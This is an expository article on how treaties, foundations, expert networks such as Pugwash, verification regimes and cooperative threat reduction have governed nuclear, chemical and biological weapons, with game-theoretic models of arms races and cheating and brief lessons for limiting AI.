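# Institutions for governing catastrophic-risk technologies: funding, expert networks, verification and cooperative security

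## The problem and the four kinds of institution

Institutions for governing catastrophic-risk technologies are the treaties, agencies, funding programmes and standing meetings through which governments, foundations and scientists try to reduce the danger from technologies that could kill on a very large scale. Most of them date from after 1945 and deal with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some are large organisations with inspectors and laboratories. Others are a few dozen specialists who meet twice a year, or a line in a defence budget. More recently, researchers have studied these institutions for lessons about artificial intelligence. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), for example, draws such lessons from five international security agreements.

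A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill a very large number of people or do lasting damage to civilisation. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, which today means over 800 million people. A war between countries with large nuclear arsenals could pass that threshold, though one stolen warhead would not. Much of the practical work still concerns individual warheads and storage sites, because outsiders can do something about those.

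Nearly every technology is to some degree dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful applications. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and studying a pathogen to make a vaccine produces knowledge useful to a weapons designer. A government that bans the dangerous use outright may therefore lose the useful one as well, but if it permits the useful one, it has to find out what its neighbours are really doing with the technology.

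### Why these technologies are hard to govern

The builder of a dangerous technology keeps most of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how AI companies have too little reason to pay for preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace and that fall on third parties. States are in much the same position, because fallout and epidemics cross borders while the state with the weapon or laboratory keeps the security or income it provides.

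The problem may persist even when the possible disaster is large enough to hit the builder too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason, using a game-theoretic model of a race to build highly capable AI. In simplified form, suppose that whichever rival deploys first gains *v*₁ and the other gains *v*₂, and that deployment by either one brings, with probability *p*, a catastrophe in which each loses *L*. Going first is worth *v*₁ − *pL*, and letting the rival go first is worth *v*₂ − *pL*. The difference is *v*₁ − *v*₂, which doesn't depend on *L*, so in this model the prospect of even an enormous catastrophe does nothing to slow the race.

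The result depends on the loss being equally likely whoever goes first, and on the rival going ahead anyway. If a player's own restraint lowers the total danger, the terms no longer cancel. Other models give different results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common hazard. In that model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, but hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. These models are not based on an observed race, but they do establish that shared danger alone does not guarantee restraint and that the outcome depends a good deal on what each side can see of the other.

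States had this difficulty long before AI companies did. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce law. In the Stag Hunt, every state most prefers that both sides disarm, followed by being the only one armed, then both being armed, and finally being the only one disarmed. A state with those preferences will still arm if it doubts that its rival will disarm, because it could otherwise end up as the only one disarmed. The temptation to arm is stronger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each state's first preference is to be the only one armed. Even a government that wants restraint cannot bind its successors to it.

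In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about how dangerous CD would be, with the US holding back while the Soviet Union built the bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of the programme thought the US margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe. Fear of CD can also cause governments to overlook mutual restraint. A British army memorandum of 1903 assessed the consequences if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the Persian–Afghan border, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

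Secrecy makes all of this worse by hiding both danger and compliance. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret while belonging to the convention that banned them, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors revealed the programme, not any procedure of the convention. A state that has given up a weapon could prove it by letting rivals inspect, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that inspectors who can confirm that a base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. On their reading, Iraq had nothing to hide after the Gulf War but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them in efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

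Some governments are willing to comply but lack the capacity, as the implementation of UN Security Council resolution 1540 showed. The resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The most alarming case began in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke apart and left nuclear weapons in four countries. Thousands of weapons experts in those countries went unpaid for months at a time.

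### Four mechanisms

Jervis listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller losses for a side whose rival cheats, smaller gains from cheating, larger losses from an arms race, and a stronger expectation on each side that the other will cooperate. Governments, scientists and foundations have built four kinds of institution that affect these conditions, each supplying something that rivals otherwise lack.

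**Expert channels** are regular unofficial or semi-official meetings that build shared understanding between specialists from rival states. Diplomats call them Track 2 when the participants attend as private individuals and Track 1.5 when officials join them. Two governments can agree on a limit only if both understand what the weapon does and which limits are technically feasible, and specialists can work that out together even when their governments are barely speaking. The meetings are not binding, but they change what each side believes about the danger and about the other's intentions.

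**Funding** supplies people and ideas before governments want them. A crisis leaves no time to train an expert or carry out a two-year study. Less than four months passed between the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 and the American law that paid for securing Soviet weapons, so the analysis behind that law had to exist, or nearly exist, when the crisis began. A foundation can pay for such work years ahead, though the work may never be needed.

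**Verification** supplies assurance. A panel of experts from sixteen governments, among them the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a definition in *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. In their account verification means collecting, collating and analysing information in order to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The definition has two halves, evidence and judgement, and the panel left ultimate responsibility for the judgement with the states themselves. It gave verification three aims:

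- to detect a violation early enough for others to respond and deny the violator its benefits
- to deter violations, which requires clear and assured consequences
- to build confidence among those who comply

Early warning reduces both the cheated state's loss and the cheating state's gain. But the panel acknowledged that with dual-use items, inspectors may be unable to detect a violation, or may see the activity but be unable to confirm that it is illicit.

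States have spent very different amounts on overseeing bans on different weapons. Rhodes and Kemp put the staff of the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban at around 500 and its yearly budget at about €70 million. The convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no verification system.

**Cooperative security assistance** supplies the money, equipment and technical help needed to comply, often from a former enemy. It is based on cooperative security, the idea of preventing threats through agreed limits, openness and joint work instead of deterrence alone. John Steinbruner, one of the idea's originators, gives its history in *Cooperative Security* (2019), in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science. In the last years of the cold war, the phrase meant a fairly modest bargain in which each side would accept the other's right to defend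 its territory and both would restrain their capacity to attack. After the Soviet collapse, it came to include joint work to raise standards of control over the arsenals and nuclear material left from the cold war. *A New Concept of Cooperative Security* (Carter, Perry and Steinbruner, 1992) called for going further, to comprehensive cooperation among the major military establishments.

Realist scholars rejected the idea as impractical in principle, because they hold that national interests conflict permanently and that only superior power protects them. Events partly supported their view. Washington and Moscow both kept large nuclear forces to deter each other, and Steinbruner himself concedes that this limited their cooperation. But the assistance still went ahead. A state can pay to destroy a rival's surplus missiles while still targeting the rest, so assistance is much easier to obtain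 than the transformation its designers intended.

| Mechanism | What is missing without it | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert channel | Shared understanding of the danger and of feasible limits | The 1978 Pugwash conference on crisis prevention, with American, Soviet and West European scholars |
| Funding | Trained people and worked-out ideas | The Carnegie Corporation's Avoiding Nuclear War programme in the 1980s |
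| Verification | Assurance that the other side is complying | Inspections and data exchanges under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026 |
| Cooperative security assistance | The means to comply | Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the US programme that began with the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 |

Between 1978 and 1991 several of these mechanisms contributed to one another. The psychiatrist David Hamburg helped to organise the 1978 meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences that brought together scientists from both sides of the cold war. In 1982 he became president of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large American foundation, and began to fund research and joint US–Soviet working groups on crisis prevention and arms control. By 1991 the people around the foundation included two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and academics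 who were studying what would happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the Soviet state fell apart. When it did, Congress passed the Nunn–Lugar Act, which committed $400 million to the problem. In the International Encyclopedia of Political Science, Steinbruner calls the Carnegie project directly instrumental in starting the programme, though he sat on the project's steering committee and is not a neutral source. The programme in turn helped verification, and the panel convened by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs credited such assistance with new methods of reporting and of checking that parties had kept their promises.

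### What would count as success

People who say that one of these institutions worked may mean three different things. An *output* is what the institution directly produced, such as missiles cut up, inspections carried out or meetings held. An *outcome* is a change in the danger itself, such as nuclear material being out of reach of thieves who could once have taken it. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institution.

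Outputs are the easiest to count. Steinbruner counts about 2,500 delivery systems deactivated jointly between 1991 and 2007. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed how the US Defense Department measured the programme. Its report, *Improvements to CTR Metrics* (2012), treats the number of missiles dismantled as a direct metric, meaning one tied directly to the objective. Where no direct metric exists, managers use proxies, as a doctor uses cholesterol to judge the risk of heart disease. The committee ranked proxies last because they capture only part of what matters.

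A dismantled missile is also close to an outcome, since nobody can launch it. Other outputs are less directly tied to reducing the danger. New locks at a storage site, for example, protect nothing if the guards go unpaid and leave. The committee wanted border programmes to report changes in interdiction rates, not just the training materials they had handed out. That is a clear improvement, but a rise in seizures could mean either better border guards or more smuggling.

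Counterfactual effect is the measure that funders and legislators most want and that evaluators can least often provide. As the National Academy of Sciences committee put it, "metrics cannot measure something that does not happen." A long period without a disaster is weak evidence that a programme works. In a hypothetical case, a programme halves the yearly chance of a disastrous nuclear theft from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of twenty years without such a theft is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, compared with 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, without the programme. Twenty years without such a theft are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the programme halved the risk as if it did nothing. An observer who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should end up about 55 per cent confident that the programme worked.

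Nobody can observe how the break-up of the Soviet Union would have gone without American money, and other causes were at work at the same time. Ukraine, for example, lacked the resources to maintain the nearly 1,700 nuclear weapons on its soil and had its own reasons to give them up. Comparison cases are of limited help. In the 1990s Russia accepted help in destroying missiles but did not keep its promises to the United States and Britain about biological weapons. However, the two efforts differed in much more than the presence of aid.

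Evaluators can do better with narrower questions. They probably cannot determine whether Nunn–Lugar prevented a nuclear attack, but they can often use records of budgets, contracts and machinery to determine whether a particular shipyard would have dismantled its submarines that year without foreign equipment. They can also ask whether funding made something happen sooner. Nunn was already trying to pass a similar law, so Congress might well have acted without the studies that foundations paid for, but very likely later, and the weapons would have stayed less secure in the meantime.

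## Judging whether a technology can be limited by agreement

Before a government convenes experts or drafts inspection rules, it needs to know whether any agreement could limit the technology. Most weapons have never been limited by one. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, a fear that inspection could in principle remove. Coe and Vaynman modeled bargaining between two states to work out when inspection is safe and when a deal can work without it.

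### A model with two requirements

In the model one state may arm and the other monitors it, while the two bargain over a set of disputed issues. Each period has the same steps:

1. The monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
2. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
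3. If it accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arms. The investment may fail. Success becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants to bargain from its new strength.
4. If the investment fails, the monitoring state may still pick up a sign of it before making its next offer.

With no deal, the arming state stays closed and keeps investing, and the monitoring state either tolerates this or fights. Under a deal the arming state refrains, and the monitoring state rewards it with better settlements for as long as it detects no cheating. Secret cheating does not pay if

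δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds
- τ is the detection probability, here the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded
- S is the surplus, meaning how much better off the two states together are with the deal than without it
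- k is the cost of one period's attempt to arm
- W is what the arming state can expect once it has the new weapons
- V is what it can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is the most that a cheating state stands to lose. It loses its reward if the arming succeeds, because success is public, or if the arming fails and the monitor notices. The combined chance is λ + τ(1 − λ). The reward cannot exceed S, because the monitoring state would prefer no deal to giving a larger reward.

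Suppose that δ = 0.95, k = 0.2, S = 2 and W − V = 8. The disputed issues are worth 1 per period, so with this δ they are worth 20 over the whole future. If λ = 0.1, the temptation is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.56. The threatened loss is 0.95 × 2 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.19 + 1.71τ, so τ has to be at least 0.37 ÷ 1.71, about 22 per cent, for the loss to match the temptation. If λ = 0.2, the temptation rises to 1.32 and the threatened loss is 0.38 + 1.52τ, so τ has to be at least about 62 per cent.

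The example only illustrates the inequality, and it simplifies by holding S and V fixed while λ doubles. A state that can arm faster would also do better without a deal, so in the full model V would tend to rise and W − V to shrink. The required detection probability would then increase by less than the example suggests, perhaps much less.

If a state can detect enough with its own satellites and spies, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise the arming state has to open itself up, and the transparency–security trade-off imposes a second requirement. Coe and Vaynman add what the monitoring state could gain in a conflict by using what its inspectors had learned to what the inspected state could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. If the sum exceeds the total value available, no settlement will keep both states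 in the deal. This limits how much openness is safe. If, in the example, openness is unsafe for the inspected state when it gives more than a 50 per cent chance of detection, the deal that needs 22 per cent is possible but the one that needs 62 per cent is not.

Without the second requirement, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the monitoring state would learn of any arming immediately and could respond at least as well as if it had never signed. In the model, faster arming matters because it requires more openness, possibly more than the ceiling allows. In an extension where both states can arm, Coe and Vaynman show that a severe trade-off on one side is enough to prevent any deal.

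The model leaves out false alarms, which would make deals harder because an honest state might be punished. It still gives practical guidance about what to limit. A cap of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden warheads shift the balance less when both sides have many. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, is easier to check than a ban on making that material into weapons. A few large plants produce the material slowly, whereas a state could turn it into weapons quickly at any of many military bases, under cover of ordinary explosives testing.

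### How the model fits the record

The great powers succeeded in limiting warships between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". The Admiralty thought small excesses in tonnage would escape notice but would not matter much.

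The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription gave a state a reserve of trained men, so only inspectors could have checked compliance. Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and it had guaranteed France against German attack in the Locarno Treaty. Inspection would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to honour that guarantee. The Americans worried about what Japan would learn about their defences in the Philippines.

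The British case does not fit the model exactly, because the inspector in the model is a rival who might exploit what it learns, and the British were worried about disappointing a friend. Coe and Vaynman also assume that inspectors could have verified compliance, citing Allied supervision of Germany after 1918, which British and French officials thought had worked. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) draws on the historian Richard Shuster for a less favorable account of that supervision. The inspectors had about 7,000 factories to consider and often could not tell military machinery from civilian. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under the guise of railway work. Limits on land and air forces may therefore have failed the transparency requirement as well as the security one.

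Another possible explanation is that governments limited the weapons they considered offensive. Coe and Vaynman found little sign of this in transcripts and internal papers from the period. Each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was a much more ambitious attempt. American advisers led by David Lilienthal had already rejected a simple ban with inspections, which they said offered "no prospect for security", according to the website HistoryCentral. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, then proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with inspectors whose findings no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build a bomb. The commission approved the plan on 31 December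 1946 with the Soviet Union abstaining, but within months the plan had failed.

At least four explanations are available:

- **Secrecy.** The Soviet side objected, as Time magazine summarised it, that inspection could not be reconciled with national security. This fits the model well. The plan aimed at zero weapons, which demands the closest monitoring, at a time when no satellite could look into the Soviet Union.
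- **Sequence.** Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a dispute over who should move first. Washington wanted international control in place before it made any reductions, and Moscow wanted the bomb banned before serious negotiation began. American officials saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe and, according to a history published by OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.
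- **The veto.** The Soviet Union would not give up its veto in the Security Council, which protected it from punishment by a hostile majority.
- **Lack of interest.** Stalin was close to having his own bomb and, in the judgement of the Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, was not about to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from these years that even broad support for radical schemes of control can be "tenuous and cynical".

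The transparency–security trade-off very probably contributed to the plan's failure, but the case is a weak test of the model. If Stalin meant to have a bomb on any terms, even inspections that posed no security risk would not have saved the plan. The dispute over the veto was about punishing violations, and better monitoring would not have settled it.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing US and Soviet strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had private doubts, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about the design of US warheads. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, which did not use inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. The negotiators also switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites could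 count silos and submarines but could not see the missiles inside.

Vaynman's later work with Volpe puts more emphasis on whether military and civilian uses can be told apart. They point out that by 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch sites but could not separate the civilian programme from the military one, because both used the same rockets and launch facilities. By the early 1970s military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. American analysts could easily tell them apart in a 1971 intelligence estimate, and Vaynman and Volpe say this had little to do with better satellites. A third change was political. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers, but by the 1970s it had caught up. All three changes came in the same few years, so this pair of cases cannot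 show which was decisive.

The two rounds of talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) had different outcomes, although the weapons stayed much the same. The land-based missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night and escape satellites, so both sides needed inspectors. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union rejected them, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled on narrower inspections that protected unrelated secrets, and the two governments signed a treaty in December 1987.

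Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger of inspections. When the Politburo discussed inspecting conventional forces in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeyev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that the leadership had come to see the trade-off as mild. But they measure its severity largely by what officials thought at the time, and officials who want a treaty have a reason to think inspections harmless, so the wish for a deal may explain some of the reassessment.

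### Distinguishability and integration

Someone designing an agreement to limit a new technology has no record of officials' fears to consult. Vaynman and Volpe offer two properties of the technology to consider instead. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use. They judge this by the technology's physical features, how separately its military and civilian versions are developed, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They judge this by its range of uses and its cost. High integration makes inspection riskier, because an inspector admitted to check one weapon may learn about many others or pick up trade secrets.

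Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. They counted some more than once because the technology changed over time, which gives 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles (2 cases): long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 | Inspection is risky, but states can often manage with little or none (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
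| **Low distinguishability** | Close inspection is necessary, but usually tolerable (6 cases): nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone" (5 cases): cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

Nuclear technology shows why low integration helps. Satellites cannot show whether an enrichment plant is producing material for power stations or for bombs, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspectors. But inspecting every reactor in a country reveals little about its army. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from civil nuclear plants. They raised no wider military objection and saw some advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

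Space technology moved from the category that is easiest to limit by agreement to the one that is hardest. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and military ones looked different from scientific ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for verification, because American officials trusted their own intelligence to spot a violation. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, and one that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Armies, shipping companies and surveyors also came to depend on satellites during that decade. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told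 Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that the information disclosed by inspections could pose an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without agreement.

The coding deserves some caution. Vaynman and Volpe drew their list from earlier studies of military innovation, US government lists of critical technologies and the texts of arms control agreements between 1816 and 2010. They left out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and made the theory look better supported, even though governments had never had much reason to ban them. For each case, they scored each attribute, weighed the attributes' relative importance and settled on "high" or "low". They published a codebook, but it has no fixed formula for weighing the attributes.

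That discretion matters most for chemicals. Chemical weapons have a narrow role in armies, while the chemical industry serves nearly every part of the economy. Vaynman and Volpe placed the technology with the low-integration cases because of its military use. If they had classified it by its civilian use, it would fall in the dead zone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which provides for inspections, would be evidence against their theory. They also treat the one agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, as support for the theory because states cannot verify it properly. The theory is difficult to refute if it can fit both agreements, so a designer should use the grid as a guide to which problem to expect.

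Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes some kinds of agreement harder, other things being equal, not that it determines whether states cooperate. They call some of their cases neutral, either because states had little interest in a limit or because a victor imposed one on a defeated country. They expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone, where they suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. For example, rivals can observe an attack on a satellite without inspecting anyone's spacecraft, but only after the damage has occurred.

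### Timing, and whether politics decides

Technology does little to explain why the INF Treaty came in 1987 and not in 1983. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman looks to domestic politics for the answer. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year, and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure what to expect from it. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest can all have this effect.

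The argument has two branches, which Vaynman calls risking and hedging, depending on how much a government trusted its rival beforehand. In risking, a government might start out 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, and so see no point in negotiating. If a change of leader in the other capital lowers that figure to 60 per cent, the government still thinks cheating more likely than not, but the possible gain may now justify a deal with intensive monitoring. In hedging, a government that was confident of its rival's restraint may have relied on an informal understanding. When it becomes less confident, it will want a written agreement, though light reporting may be enough.

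Vaynman's account of the INF Treaty follows the first branch. On 10 September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been asking similar questions about Reagan, who was weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal and by Republican losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped bring about the treaty. She also studies the Egyptian–Israeli peace treaty of 1979, the Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan in 1999 and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015. She then tests the idea statistically on pairs of rival states, using changes of leader and cabinet and counts of demonstrations, riots and strikes.

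Governments change far more often than rivals sign treaties, so political upheaval creates at most an opportunity for agreement, and someone has to be ready to use it. In late 1983, just after the first talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) had collapsed, the US Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor missile factories. By the time Soviet policy shifted, the laboratory had a demonstration site.

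Many scholars would go further than Vaynman and say that politics decides whether a technology can be limited, with verification serving mainly as an excuse. Some evidence supports this view. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would have found unsafe at home, because they were confident that Moscow would refuse and leave them with the moral high ground. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks and doves in Washington disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much its cheating would matter militarily. If inspections had carried no risk, both governments could have accepted whatever level of inspection satisfied the most suspicious faction. This answer covers hawks who wanted better verification, but not those who wanted no limits at all.

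A comparison across technologies is more persuasive. In June 1979 the superpowers signed SALT II, on ballistic missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. In 1987 they signed the INF Treaty and again failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons. Each time, the same governments were negotiating over both technologies and the state of their relations was the same, which suggests that the technology made a difference. The comparison is imperfect because either side may have valued anti-satellite weapons more highly. Technology seems to determine which limits are possible, while whether states adopt them and how long they last seems to depend on politics. Political changes can undo even a limit that is easy to verify. Battleships were no easier to hide in 1936 than in 1922, but by then political changes in Germany and Japan had led both countries to abandon the naval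 limits.

### A diagnostic checklist

1. Would each government be better off with the limit than with unrestrained competition? If one of them expects to win the race, or to catch up soon, verification will not bring it to the table.
2. Which part of the technology is large, slow to build and easy to tell from civilian equipment? Consider limiting that part, as the SALT negotiators did with launchers.
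3. How quickly could a cheat succeed, and how much would it gain? The answers set the minimum detection probability.
4. Can each side reach that minimum with its own satellites and intelligence? If so, leave inspectors out.
5. If not, what else would inspectors see? Ask the people responsible for the inspected side's secrets, including those who guard its rulers. American officials largely missed this fear in Iraq.
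6. Could narrower access, a purpose-built sensor or a trusted third party protect those secrets and still keep detection above the minimum? If not, consider rules on behaviour.
7. Has anything recently made either side less sure of the other? If nothing has, prepare the technical work now and wait.

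## Opening a channel between experts on rival sides

A government cannot answer some of these questions alone. Only the other side's specialists know what inspectors would see in their plants, and few people are persuaded by an interested party's estimate of what instruments can detect. In September 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had picked up the signal no farther than 400 kilometres away, which would have made a ban on such tests very hard to check. Seismologists protested and the official figure rose to 3,700 kilometres, as the Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console recounts in *The GSE Story* (2025). An expert channel lets specialists from both sides settle such points before their governments have to bargain over them.

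### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences grew out of alarm over nuclear fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than its designers expected, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, killing one. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries met at the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton's estate in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the participants wanted to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with one another and educate the public.

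They set up a Continuing Committee of three Britons, an American and a Russian. It met two or three times a year, mostly in London, and chose the place, topics and participants for each conference. From 1958 it also encouraged scientists to form national groups. Ten existed by 1962, and another twelve by 1967. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that these groups differed in character, affiliation and fundraising, and that although Russell and Einstein favoured world government, they left a decidedly decentralised organisation. This arrangement let each group adapt to its own political system.

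By 1962 a Pugwash conference had 175 participants, too many for detailed work, so Pugwash added smaller symposia and, from 1964, study groups on subjects such as European security and biological weapons. It still runs dialogues on nuclear risk, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York supported with a grant in 2023.

### Choices in building a channel

Meetings between rival experts need a sponsor to invite them and pay their fares. A rich individual can do both quickly and without asking a government, as Cyrus Eaton did for the first, second and fifth Pugwash conferences. But Eaton was also an outspoken friend of the Soviet Union. In September 1960 American newspapers reported him as saying that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The historian Carola Sachse found that the three American members of the Continuing Committee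 reacted more strongly than officials in Washington. The committee broke with him to protect its reputation for neutrality. During the 1960s the science academy of each host country paid instead, which brought steadier money and some prestige but also involved the host government more closely. The safest arrangement is probably to have funders in more than one country, none of them indispensable. Foundations can fill part of this role, as Carnegie did with its US–Soviet study groups in the 1980s.

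The convener then has to choose between independent scientists and officials attending in a private capacity. Independent scientists can explore a position that their government rejects, because nobody will mistake it for an offer. Officials know what their government could accept and can take ideas directly back to it, but they have a policy to defend. Pugwash invited individuals, not countries or institutions, but their independence varied. The Soviet participants in the first conference included an administrator from the presidium of the Academy of Sciences, according to the Russian science news site Scientific Russia. The most useful participants are often scientists who hold no government post but whom ministers consult.

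Confidentiality rules protect people who change their minds. Pugwash kept journalists out of its discussions and published a statement of findings and recommendations afterwards. Its committee also sent proceedings and a newsletter to about 850 recipients, including heads of state. Publishing joint conclusions without attributing remarks largely avoids two problems. A channel that publishes nothing reaches only the people its members know and invites suspicion at home, and if a channel publishes who said what, its members will repeat official positions.

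A channel with a broad agenda can take up new issues as they arise. Pugwash's 1958 Vienna declaration had seven sections, ranging from the hazards of bomb tests to the responsibilities of scientists, and a few years later the conferences could take up missile defence without changing their purpose. A channel limited to a single technical question is more likely to produce a result that both sides can check, and governments can let their experts work on it without making political concessions. But a narrow agenda may leave out the most important issues. For example, the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA kept biological warfare off the agenda.

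Finally, somebody with power has to hear the results. Heads of state sent messages of support to the Pugwash conferences in the 1960s, but such messages do not by themselves give experts access to decision-makers. Personal connections are quick and discreet, though they disappear when the official or the scientist leaves. A formal reporting line survives such changes but lets governments set the mandate. Before the first meeting, a convener can ask each participant whom they will brief afterwards.

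### What can be traced to Pugwash

In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting developed the idea of a "black box", a sealed set of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. British Pugwash (2025) credits this meeting and the discussions that followed with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The black box cannot have contributed much to the terms, because the treaty left out underground tests, the only tests the boxes were needed to monitor. Pugwash's early discussions of fallout are more directly connected to the treaty, which moved testing underground. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical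 expert.

Other assessments give Pugwash more credit. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a literature review by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation. The review found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in the 1963 treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. But much of the testimony comes from participants. For example, Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* reports that Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet group, claimed in 1972 that Pugwash had examined proposals later used in a series of agreements.

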